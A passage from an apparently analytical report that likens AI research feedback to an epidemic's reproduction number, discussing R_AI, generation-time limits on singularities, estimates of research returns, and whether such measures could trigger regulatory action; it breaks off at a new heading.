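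Changes in testing can also distort estimates of R. If tests always find one infection in ten, the case count is far too low, but the estimate of R is still correct because the missing share cancels out. But if the true number of infections is constant and the share that tests find rises from 20 to 30 per cent over one generation, recorded cases rise by half and R appears to be 1.5 instead of 1. For this reason, Gostic and colleagues recommend regular surveillance with fixed testing rules. They also warn that standard margins of error leave out several of these problems, so R can seem clearly above or below 1 when it isn't.

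### Is the growth rate a better guide?

The growth rate avoids one of these problems because calculating it doesn't require the generation time. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, argue that epidemiologists have undervalued the growth rate and that it can serve as a threshold just as R can. R is above 1 exactly when the growth rate, k, is above zero, as long as infections come from within the population. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, object that officials and the media paid too much attention to R, when anyone could see from the case data whether growth was slowing or had reversed.

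Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, agree only in part. Daily counts are too erratic to give a growth rate directly, so analysts smooth them first, and how they do this affects the result. Estimating R also smooths the data, because it takes a weighted average of past infections. But those weights come from the generation times, whereas analysts can choose the weights for a growth rate more or less arbitrarily.

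R is more informative than the growth rate if the generation times are right, because analysts can calculate the growth rate from R but need further assumptions to do the reverse. The growth rate is safer if the generation times are wrong. In a simulation based on Ebola, Parag and colleagues assumed an average generation time a third shorter than the true one. The estimates of R changed noticeably, while the growth rates calculated from them became less certain but stayed mostly stable.

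The error in R is smallest near the threshold of 1. Suppose every transmission happens after six days but analysts assume four. If cases double every three days, they will estimate R at 2.5 when it is 4. If cases grow by 2 per cent a day, they will estimate 1.08 when it is 1.13. In both cases they correctly conclude that the epidemic is growing.

Delays and changes in testing matter most when R is near 1, because a small error can move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. They also affect estimates of the growth rate, which require fewer assumptions than estimates of R but equally good data.

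### What each quantity can trigger

A health service needs a case count to know whether its hospitals can cope today. UKHSA points out that a reproduction number (R) of 1 means something very different with 100,000 people infected than with 1,000. Parag and colleagues write that an epidemic that is stable at a high level may be unacceptable, because many more people will soon be infected.

The health service also needs the growth rate to work out how long it has to prepare, but it does not need R. A city with 30 admissions a day and a limit of 120 will reach that limit in about five weeks if admissions grow by 4 per cent a day, and in six days if they double every three days.

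R is most useful for deciding how strong the response has to be. If R is 2, a government must prevent half of all transmissions to stop the growth, however long each generation of infections takes. R therefore gives more than the direction of change, which is all that UKHSA says it gives. The growth rate is usually enough to show the direction and is easier to estimate.

Outside infections are the exception. Suppose R in a region is 0.8, so local transmission is dying out, but travellers bring in 20 cases in one generation, 40 in the next and 80 in the one after. Total cases rise from 20 to 56 to about 125. Anyone who assumed that all the new cases were local would calculate an R of 2.8 between the first two generations, and might close schools when travel controls would do more. Gostic and colleagues note that the standard methods can allow for imported cases if someone identifies them first.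 The growth rate is correct here, but it doesn't show whether the outbreak could sustain itself. Growth in outside inputs creates the same difficulty for AI research.

*Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022), which draws on models behind the official British estimates, concludes that no single measure is enough to guide policy. Austin's system suggests that the trigger can still be a single number. City officials only had to watch hospital admissions, while the researchers used growth, transmission and hospital capacity to choose the thresholds.

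## Can AI research be given a reproduction number?

An epidemic's reproduction number shows whether each infection causes, on average, more than one new infection. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences proposes an equivalent for AI research, called R_AI. When R_AI is above 1, a small gain in AI leads to a larger gain in the next round of development. Ord studies the generation time of AI research, which limits how quickly such gains can build up.

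### Gain, losses and hardening

Burtsev starts with the recursive gain, a, which is how much an improvement in AI could speed up research if nothing got in the way. If a 1 per cent improvement in AI could make research 1 per cent more productive, a is 1. Part of that gain never reaches the next model, because reviewers are busy, experiments wait for chips or the AI's work fails its tests. The share that does reach it is χ (chi). χ describes the whole development process rather than how independently the AI works, so a company where people check the AI's ideas quickly can have a higher χ than a fully automated one whose output often fails evaluation.

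Research also gets harder as easy discoveries are used up, which works against this gain. Sigma (σ) measures this effect. If a 1 per cent improvement makes further research 0.5 per cent less productive, σ is 0.5.

To connect the three, Burtsev measures capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Let z be the logarithm of how far that cost has fallen, so that a 1 per cent improvement raises z by about 0.01. The pace of progress is

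ż(t) = b × f[z(t)] × e^(Φ[z(t − τ)]).

Here b is the baseline productivity of research, which depends on staff, money and chips. The factor f shrinks as discoveries get harder, and σ is the rate at which it shrinks as z rises. The last factor is the boost from AI, and Φ rises with z at the rate χa. The boost depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because a company has to test an improvement, train a model with it and deploy that model before it helps anyone do research.

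Now suppose a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Call this lead u, and the company's current pace v. The lead slows research immediately, because one of the easier discoveries is gone. After the delay it speeds research up, because better AI starts to help. For a small lead,

u̇(t) = v × [χa × u(t − τ) − σ × u(t)].

The lead holds steady when χa equals σ, grows when χa is larger and fades when it is smaller. The reproduction number is the ratio of the two:

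R_AI = χa / σ.

If a is 1, χ is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, R_AI is 1.2.

The pace v cancels out because it multiplies both terms. If a company doubles its pace by hiring people and buying chips, AI's contributions arrive twice as fast and the easy discoveries run out twice as fast, so the balance between them stays the same.

When z is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the total elasticity E equals 1 + χa − σ, so R_AI is above 1 exactly when E is above 1. In the Jones model, σ is β and R_AI equals the product rq, which Cunningham and colleagues put at roughly 0.6. Burtsev notes that this group independently reached a closely related condition. His version adds the delay and separates losses in the pipeline from the usefulness of the AI.

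### Crossing 1 without speeding up

Burtsev simulates five cases that differ only in the recursive gain, to show what different values of R_AI would mean over time. Capability starts at 0 and can reach at most 1, the limit of the current approach to AI. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5, and superintelligence at 0.8. The share χ starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI improves, while σ starts at 2 and rises without limit near the frontier. The delay is six months.

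| Recursive gain a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Burtsev set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, in line with two expert surveys, and chose the other values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the years are not forecasts. Nobody has directly measured a, the rise in χ or the hardening of the frontier. The table can still show how the quantities relate. For instance, feedback changes the date of superintelligence much more than the date of AGI, because its effects compound. Two forecasters who differ by four years about when AGI arrives could differ by nine years about how long it then takes to reach superintelligence.

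The case with a gain of 3 is the most useful for designing a trigger. R_AI starts at 0.75, passes 1 after nearly three years, peaks at 1.06 and falls below 1 again almost five years later, well before AGI. Solving Burtsev's equation for the years when R_AI is above 1 gives an almost constant pace, about 7 per cent below where it started. While R_AI is below 1, progress slows because the feedback is too weak to make up for research getting harder. The slowdown ends once R_AI passes 1, but R_AI stays so close to 1 that the pace barely recovers.

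A regulator using a historical baseline would therefore measure a speedup multiple of about 0.93 and a rate of increase near zero throughout the supercritical period, so neither trigger would fire. If the regulator instead used an estimate of progress without AI as the baseline, the multiple would rise from about 1.2 to 1.6 over the same years, because progress would have slowed much more without AI. The regulator could then see AI's contribution, but still not that R_AI had passed 1.

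Progress can also be fast while R_AI is low. If the company with no feedback had ten times the baseline productivity, its R_AI would still be zero, but it would reach AGI in 2.4 years, sooner than the company with a gain of 15. Even with ordinary resources, the company with a gain of 0.5 reaches superintelligence 22 years earlier than it would without feedback, although its R_AI never exceeds 0.18.

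Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark cannot show whether a company's reproduction number is above or below 1. That requires estimates of the gain and the hardening over several development cycles. But pace and feedback are fully separate only in his simplest model. In practice, more chips could also shorten the delay, or raise χ by letting researchers test more of the AI's ideas.

A shortage of chips can also delay deployment without changing R_AI. In another of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. With a gain of 3, software alone would take about 12 years to advance from AGI to superintelligence. If the supply at AGI were twice what AGI needed, building enough computing power would take almost 16 years. The software would then be ready before the company could run it, which could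 give a government extra time after a warning based on R_AI.

### Several laboratories together

AI companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and use the same tools. An improvement at one company can therefore speed up research at another, and the second company's discoveries can later help the first. Burtsev represents this with a table, or matrix, showing how much each company's gains add to its own future gains and to everyone else's. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which economists also use for feedback between software and chips.

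Suppose three companies each have an R_AI of 0.6, and a 1 per cent lead at any one of them also adds 0.25 per cent to each of the others' leads in the next round. If nothing spread between companies, a 1 per cent lead at one would shrink to 0.6 per cent and then 0.36 per cent. But if all three start 1 per cent ahead, each will be 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 per cent ahead in the next round. The group's reproduction number is therefore 1.1, although each company's own is only 0.6.

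Burtsev compares three such arrangements, again with invented parameters. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts at exactly 1. In the second, every laboratory is below 1, but they share a lot. In the third, rival blocs of countries spend more on research but exchange results slowly.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay | Years to first AGI | Years from there to superintelligence |
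|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The rival blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort. The open group puts in the least effort but moves from AGI to superintelligence fastest, because its members' improvements reinforce one another.

A rule that tests companies one at a time could therefore miss a self-amplifying industry. Each company's auditor would count rivals' discoveries as an outside input, which is correct for a single company but not for the industry, because those discoveries come from within it. An industry-wide trigger would avoid this error, but someone would have to estimate how much companies learn from one another, including through informal channels that no company records.

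### The delay sets a speed limit

R_AI shows whether a small lead grows, and the delay helps determine how fast. If the lead grows at a steady rate k, Burtsev's equation for it becomes

R_AI = [1 + k/(vσ)] × e^(kτ).

In epidemiology, this formula describes a disease in which people infect nobody for a time τ after catching it, then infect others at a constant rate until they recover, after a further 1/(vσ) on average. The average generation time is τ + 1/(vσ). Faster research shortens 1/(vσ) but not τ.

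The effect can be large. Suppose improvements take six months to feed back into research at the company with an R_AI of 1.2 and a σ of 0.5. A pace of 1.1 corresponds to tripling efficiency every year.

| Pace v, per year | Average generation time | Growth of a lead, per year | Growth with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.3 years | 8% | 11% |
| 11 | 8 months | 27% | 110% |
| 110 | 6 months | 35% | 1,100% |

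However fast research becomes, the growth rate stays below ln(R_AI)/τ, which is 36 per cent here. Only a higher R_AI or a shorter delay, τ, can raise this limit. With an R_AI of 1.4, a lead would take at least a year to double with a six-month delay, but could double in about two months with a one-month delay. A regulator who knew R_AI but not the delay could not tell which of these cases to prepare for.

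Adding AI researchers may not speed up research enough for the delay to become the main constraint. Doubling every input to research doesn't necessarily double progress, because research teams can duplicate one another's work (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

### Why growth need not reach a vertical asymptote

In the simplest economic models, if total elasticity is fixed above 1, AI efficiency becomes infinite by a definite date, a result mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that this depends on treating feedback as instantaneous.

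If each cycle takes three months, only four cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If AI improves by 10 per cent in one cycle, 20 per cent in the next and 40 per cent in the one after, its doubling time keeps falling even though its generation time hasn't changed. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence that growth is accelerating, but not that a singularity is approaching.

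Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time and their gains add up to an unlimited total. He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the new computers, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the researchers complete infinitely many doublings in that time.

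But suppose no cycle can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce anything new. The first five doublings go as before. By the end of the fourth year, computers are 64 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. A year later, they are about 260,000 times as fast. The one-month minimum prevents the singularity, but progress is still too fast for a government to follow.

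A shrinking generation time is not sufficient for a singularity either. If successive cycles took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no singularity even if AI improved enormously in every cycle.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, reaches a similar result for the Jones model of research. It assumes that AI does all the research and that efficiency at first doubles about every 4.5 months. With Chan and colleagues' central values, which make r about 1.39, efficiency becomes infinite after about 17 months if feedback is instantaneous, but it never becomes infinite if feedback has a fixed delay, however short. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had become 10 times as efficient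 would be 100 times as efficient 6.4 months later, and 10,000 times as efficient after another 6.4 months.

The logarithm grows at the rate ln(r)/τ. This is Burtsev's limit again, because R_AI equals r when AI does all the research. Burtsev derived the limit for small leads, and Li and colleagues show that in their model the whole trajectory eventually follows it. Their proof requires all feedback through AI labour to be subject to the delay, so it wouldn't cover a company with some instantaneous feedback.

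Real AI development has several generation times at once. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, a better way of pretraining models takes months, and a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task) takes seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI development, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones also advance.

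He describes a plausible course in which AI shortens generation times from human to machine timescales. Growth would be faster than exponential while this happened. Once generation times couldn't fall further, progress would become exponential, at a much faster rate than before, and eventually level off. The rate of increase would be back near zero when progress was fastest, as it would be under a compute ceiling.

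Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This would be easier than measuring R_AI, since a company knows when it started and finished a training run. But the whole loop takes longer than the run because it also includes the time it takes researchers to start benefiting from the new model.

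### What carries over from epidemics

The comparison helps in choosing how strong a response should be. Bringing an epidemic's R down to 1 requires preventing a share 1 − 1/R of transmissions. The same formula gives the share by which χ has to fall to bring R_AI down to 1, which is 29 per cent if R_AI is 1.4. More human review of AI-generated changes before they enter the next model could achieve this, if it kept enough of the gain from reaching that model.

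Li and colleagues show that taking a fixed share of AI researchers off capabilities work in a fully automated company only delays the acceleration. The company does less research, but each further improvement in AI still raises its research effort by the same percentage. To turn the acceleration into steady exponential growth, the diverted share has to keep increasing. With an r of 1.39, it has to be 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. The share still working on capabilities has to fall by about 0.28 per cent (again 1 − 1/r) for each 1 per cent rise in capability. Li and colleagues show with a separate example that even steady growth may be too fast for oversight to keep up.

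A one-time cut in a company's chips would also slow research without changing R_AI in Burtsev's basic model. It could delay gains but wouldn't stop them from amplifying.

### Where the comparison fails

AI progress continues when R_AI is below 1, because people and computing power produce improvements without help from AI. Similarly, an epidemic with an R below 1 continues only if travellers keep bringing in cases. A fall in R_AI from 1.1 to 0.9 would therefore mean the extra gains from AI feedback had started to fade, but the company could still be advancing quickly.

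**Counting improvements.** Health officials miss many infections, but they know what counts as one. It is less clear what counts as one improvement in AI, which can be a slightly faster program or a new way of training every model. Mathematics research has a similar problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Li and colleagues report that the original release grouped related results into 372 families. Someone counting new ideas could start from 722, 719 or 372, and none of these numbers would measure how important the ideas were.

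The size of each improvement also affects how much warning is possible. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating in a known way. If each improvement makes AI 1 per cent better, the observer needs 130 of them to decide with an error rate of 5 per cent. These take about 6.6 months on average, leaving ten months before the model's singularity. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months, leaving less than two months. By then the pace of progress has risen more than tenfold. When improvements are large and rare, chance makes the trend hard to see, as it does in an outbreak with few cases. A real regulator would have less information than this observer and would not know how large the improvements would be.

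The value of R_AI depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency raises research productivity by 0.9 per cent through AI but lowers it by 1.5 per cent because further discoveries are harder. On Burtsev's logarithmic scale, R_AI is 0.6, which means the percentage growth rate of efficiency is falling. On a linear scale, R_AI is 1.8, which means the absolute amount of efficiency added each month is rising. Both values are correct, because an R_AI of 1 means exponential growth on the logarithmic scale and straight-line growth on the linear one.

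Counting infected people doesn't require a similar choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. He shows that the choice of scale often affects whether growth is faster than exponential, but matters much less to whether it is heading for a singularity. A law that set a threshold of 1 would therefore have to specify the scale as well as the tasks. Burtsev's measure does this in principle, but someone would still have to choose the tasks, their weights and the required standard.

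In an epidemic, R usually falls as more people catch the disease and become immune. R_AI can rise at first, because better AI contributes more to the next model, and then fall as research becomes harder. It would also jump if a scientific breakthrough opened up new room for improvement, much as a more transmissible variant raises R. An R_AI of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee that the next measurement will be below 1, and a company could go through a second period of amplification after a breakthrough.

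Burtsev's threshold applies only to a small lead around a company's current course and doesn't predict where that course ends. In all his simulations, R_AI falls below 1 near the frontier, even after it has been as high as 5.3. Ord concludes more generally that whether a singularity occurs depends on how feedback behaves all the way up, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm one or rule it out. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at whether the elasticity is rising and how far generation times can fall.

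## Can the returns to AI research be measured well enough to trigger action?

A trigger based on self-sustaining acceleration needs an estimate of the loop strength, rq. This is the returns to research (r) multiplied by the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent (q). Figures that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 imply a loop strength of about 0.56, below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, but plausible changes to their inputs give values from below 0.2 to above 1. That range is too wide for a law that would halt a company's research when the estimate crossed 1, though the trend in the estimate could justify less disruptive measures.

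### Returns in past research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but this works only if the pace of progress has become steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this method with a better one, fitting the Jones equation, on data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing power, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and effort by 23 per cent, so division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the Jones equation to the same records gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

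The fitted equation explains the gap. It puts λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so effort growing by 23 per cent a year could sustain a pace of only about 19 per cent. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, and by the equation its pace should have been falling by about 17 per cent a year. Because the burst was temporary, simple division overstates r. When the pace is rising, the method instead understates r, as long as the measure of effort includes AI's work. It is therefore least reliable when research is speeding up, which is when a regulator would most want to use it.

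Most fields have much poorer records than chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. In each field the researchers had only a single average growth rate for efficiency, and they measured effort by the number of authors publishing relevant papers. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly so. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess because the data are better.

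The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite come from Ho and Whitfill, who returned to the question in 2025 for three subfields of AI. They too used counts of papers, which miss ideas that cross between fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the research that produced it.

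Forethought combined the earlier estimates with its own judgement. It raised them by up to a factor of two to account for improvements made after a model's main training and for models running faster, and allowed for perhaps another doubling from new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which it halved to 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between most of the central estimates and 1.

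The newest calibration, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r for the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
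| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software, hardware fixed | none given | 0.5–2 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Even that describes research after full automation, not the loop today.

### What to count as progress and as effort

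Much of the disagreement about r comes from which research inputs are counted. Suppose the efficiency of AI training triples every year, a continuous growth rate of 1.1. Dividing that by the equivalent rate for staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year, gives an r of 1.3. Using research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which has grown by only about 23 per cent a year, gives 5.3. Adding computing power for experiments to the companies' staff gives 0.96. Each choice is defensible, because companies use ideas from outside researchers and need chips to test them.

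The growth of efficiency is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for all of a company's methods together. If effort triples every year, these estimates imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1.

In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability*, acceleration sustains itself only if running costs and the share of tasks that only people can do both fall fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, though according to the paper this share should not be read as a probability. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those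 with the fastest fifth.

The condition on human tasks looks easier to meet, with a central value of 3.45, but its range of 0.60 to 8.22 also includes 1. The estimate assumes that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. That figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and including tasks of one to four hours would lower it to about 30 per cent.

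Even good data on r would not show how fast an acceleration would be, because that also depends on β. When effort and efficiency both grow smoothly, the data can give a clear estimate of r, the ratio of λ to β, without giving clear estimates of λ and β themselves. Erdil and colleagues found that 67 years of American productivity data were only about as informative as three years of data for separating λ from β, because productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together.

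### Whether labour can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two conflicting answers on whether labour can replace computing power for experiments, both based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If labour and computing power are easy to substitute, a company should shift strongly towards whichever has become cheaper. The elasticity of substitution measures this shift as the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A value below 1 means that a shortage of computing power would eventually limit research.

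Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, while models grew so fast that the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

The data can't show which version is right. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which would mean that experiments used nine times as much computing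 as training. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticity would not be affected, but it would be if the true ratio changed over the decade. The first version is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated, since a different method lowered its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of research effort. If computing power for experiments makes up two-thirds of effort, q is one-third even when AI does all the researchers' work, so r would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would then imply a loop strength of only 0.4 to 0.6 after full automation. They conclude that more analysis of the same historical data will not settle the question and that experiments are needed, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their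 progress.

### The loop strength in 2026

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues use their rough estimate of 1 for r and measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where 1 per cent more training compute adds about 0.065 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, raising the index by one point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. With an r of 1, that takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

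Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has published a measurement of that, so Cunningham and colleagues compare models further apart. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Spread evenly over 16 points, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the survey for Claude Mythos Preview comes to ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent a point. Multiplying the three parts gives

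rq = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

Each efficiency gain then produces just over half the research effort needed for another gain of the same size. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

| Change to the calculation | r | Effort added per index point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Staff gained 1.6x, not 4x | 1 | 3% | 0.19 |
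| Labour is a third of research effort | 1 | 3% | 0.19 |
| The newest point adds twice the average | 1 | 17% | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |

The survey figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues call it "very likely to be an overestimate", and Todd cites an alternative estimate of 1.6x, shown in the table. The calculation also treats a fourfold gain for staff as a fourfold rise in all research effort, although effort includes computing power. Correcting both problems would lower the loop strength to about 0.06.

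An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the effect of each point. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to help research more as models improve, and think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's surveys do not yet show such an increase. The rise from a median of 2x with Claude Opus 4.6 to 4x with Mythos Preview came with about eight index points, which is again 9 per cent a point. Starting from the mean of 2.5x instead gives 6 per cent a point and a loop strength of 0.38.

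According to Cotra, staff have since informally reported about 12x. If a gain of fewer than about seven index points produced the rise from 4x to 12x, the loop strength would be above 1. If the rise took 14 points, roughly what six months at Anthropic's recent pace would bring, the loop strength would be about 0.5. Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but give no figure.

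The 6.5 is uncertain too, because better algorithms may not work like extra compute. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 of that gain depended on training larger models. If such gains need ever more compute, a company with fixed hardware would get less capability from each new algorithm than the calibration assumes.

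### A check from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the loop without asking staff how productive they feel. Older estimates of how companies can trade training costs for running costs imply that a one-point improvement is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If companies spend efficiently, research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers.

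With an r of 1 and the higher figure, the loop reaches the threshold when about half of research spending goes on running AI. With the lower figure, it would fall just short even if all research spending went on running AI. If the share were 10 per cent, the loop strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2. The share would have to be between 29 and 58 per cent to match the 0.56 from the staff survey.

No company publishes this share, though it is rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth raises q, because better models then improve a larger part of the research. But it also makes total effort grow faster, which lowers the estimate of r unless efficiency also grows faster. If running AI made up 5 per cent of research spending and grew at that rate while everything else tripled yearly, r would be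 estimated at 0.73 instead of 1.

The value of additional AI labour may also fall quickly as spending rises. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. This was only one optimisation task, so it can't represent all AI research.

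### What companies could measure

Most of the missing figures already exist in company accounts and training records.

| Missing figure | What it would help estimate | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Spending on researchers, separate from other staff | Growth of effort | Total staff, growing two- to threefold a year |
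| Computing power for experiments, by year | Growth of effort and computing bottlenecks | Estimates for a few companies |
| Computing power for running AI researchers | Growth of effort and q | Almost nothing |

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Forethought proposes that companies measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders.

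A company's accounts alone cannot show what it would achieve with a different mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing, which would be expensive, or varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would cost less. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still. If they expected 10 per cent more progress from doubling either alone but 60 per cent more from doubling both, their answers would imply that labour and computing power are poor substitutes. Managers can misjudge this, as staff can misjudge their own productivity.

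A trial could also measure how much a better model adds to research by randomly giving some teams a newer model than others. Suppose output varies between teams with a standard deviation of about 50 per cent. If the two models were one point apart, a company would need more than 400 teams in each group to tell a gain of 9 per cent per point from one of 15 per cent. If they were ten points apart, about five teams in each group would be enough. But that trial would measure the average gain over the ten points, so it could miss a recent increase.

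### Whether the estimate could have legal force

Suppose a law required a pause when the estimated loop strength passed 1, and estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the estimate were 1.1, there would still be a 45 per cent chance that the loop was below the threshold. A regulator would have to wait for an estimate of about 3.1 to be 95 per cent sure that it was above. Low estimates would not be very reassuring either, because even at 0.56 there would be about a 20 per cent chance that the loop had already crossed the threshold.

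A company facing a pause could also choose the most favourable definition of effort or efficiency, and a court would have little basis for rejecting it. A law could prevent this by fixing the formula and the data in advance, as Germany did when it specified the Robert Koch Institute's case counts. This would make the result reproducible but no more accurate. *Efficiency vs Capability* calculates that reducing its central estimate of the returns by about 6 per cent would rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in its model. Current data could not show whether a company had achieved such a small reduction.

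A supporter of a returns trigger can reply that the trend is easier to measure than the value, because an error that inflates every estimate by the same proportion cancels out. This requires asking the same questions about the same kind of work each time, and the trend alone isn't enough to predict when the loop strength will cross 1. If it doubles every year, it will cross 1 in ten months if its true value is now 0.56, but in nearly two and a half years if its true value is 0.19.

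A rising trend therefore can't justify a pause by itself, but it could reasonably trigger a duty to give auditors spending data, run the trials and prepare safeguards, since these steps do little harm if the alarm is false. The share of research spending that goes on running AI would be a good first measure. If that share rises from 5 to 20 per cent while r and the value of each index point stay the same, the loop becomes four times as strong, whatever those two values are. Auditors could check the share against company accounts, but they would need a strict rule for separating AI that does research from AI that serves customers.

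## What did each quantity show in 2026?

By the end of 2026, public evidence put the speedup multiple at about 2x for one company, Anthropic. Evidence was mixed on whether AI progress was still speeding up, and no published figure could show whether the returns to research had crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Some of the most quoted numbers measured how much of the work AI was doing, which is different from all three quantities.

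### How much of the work AI did

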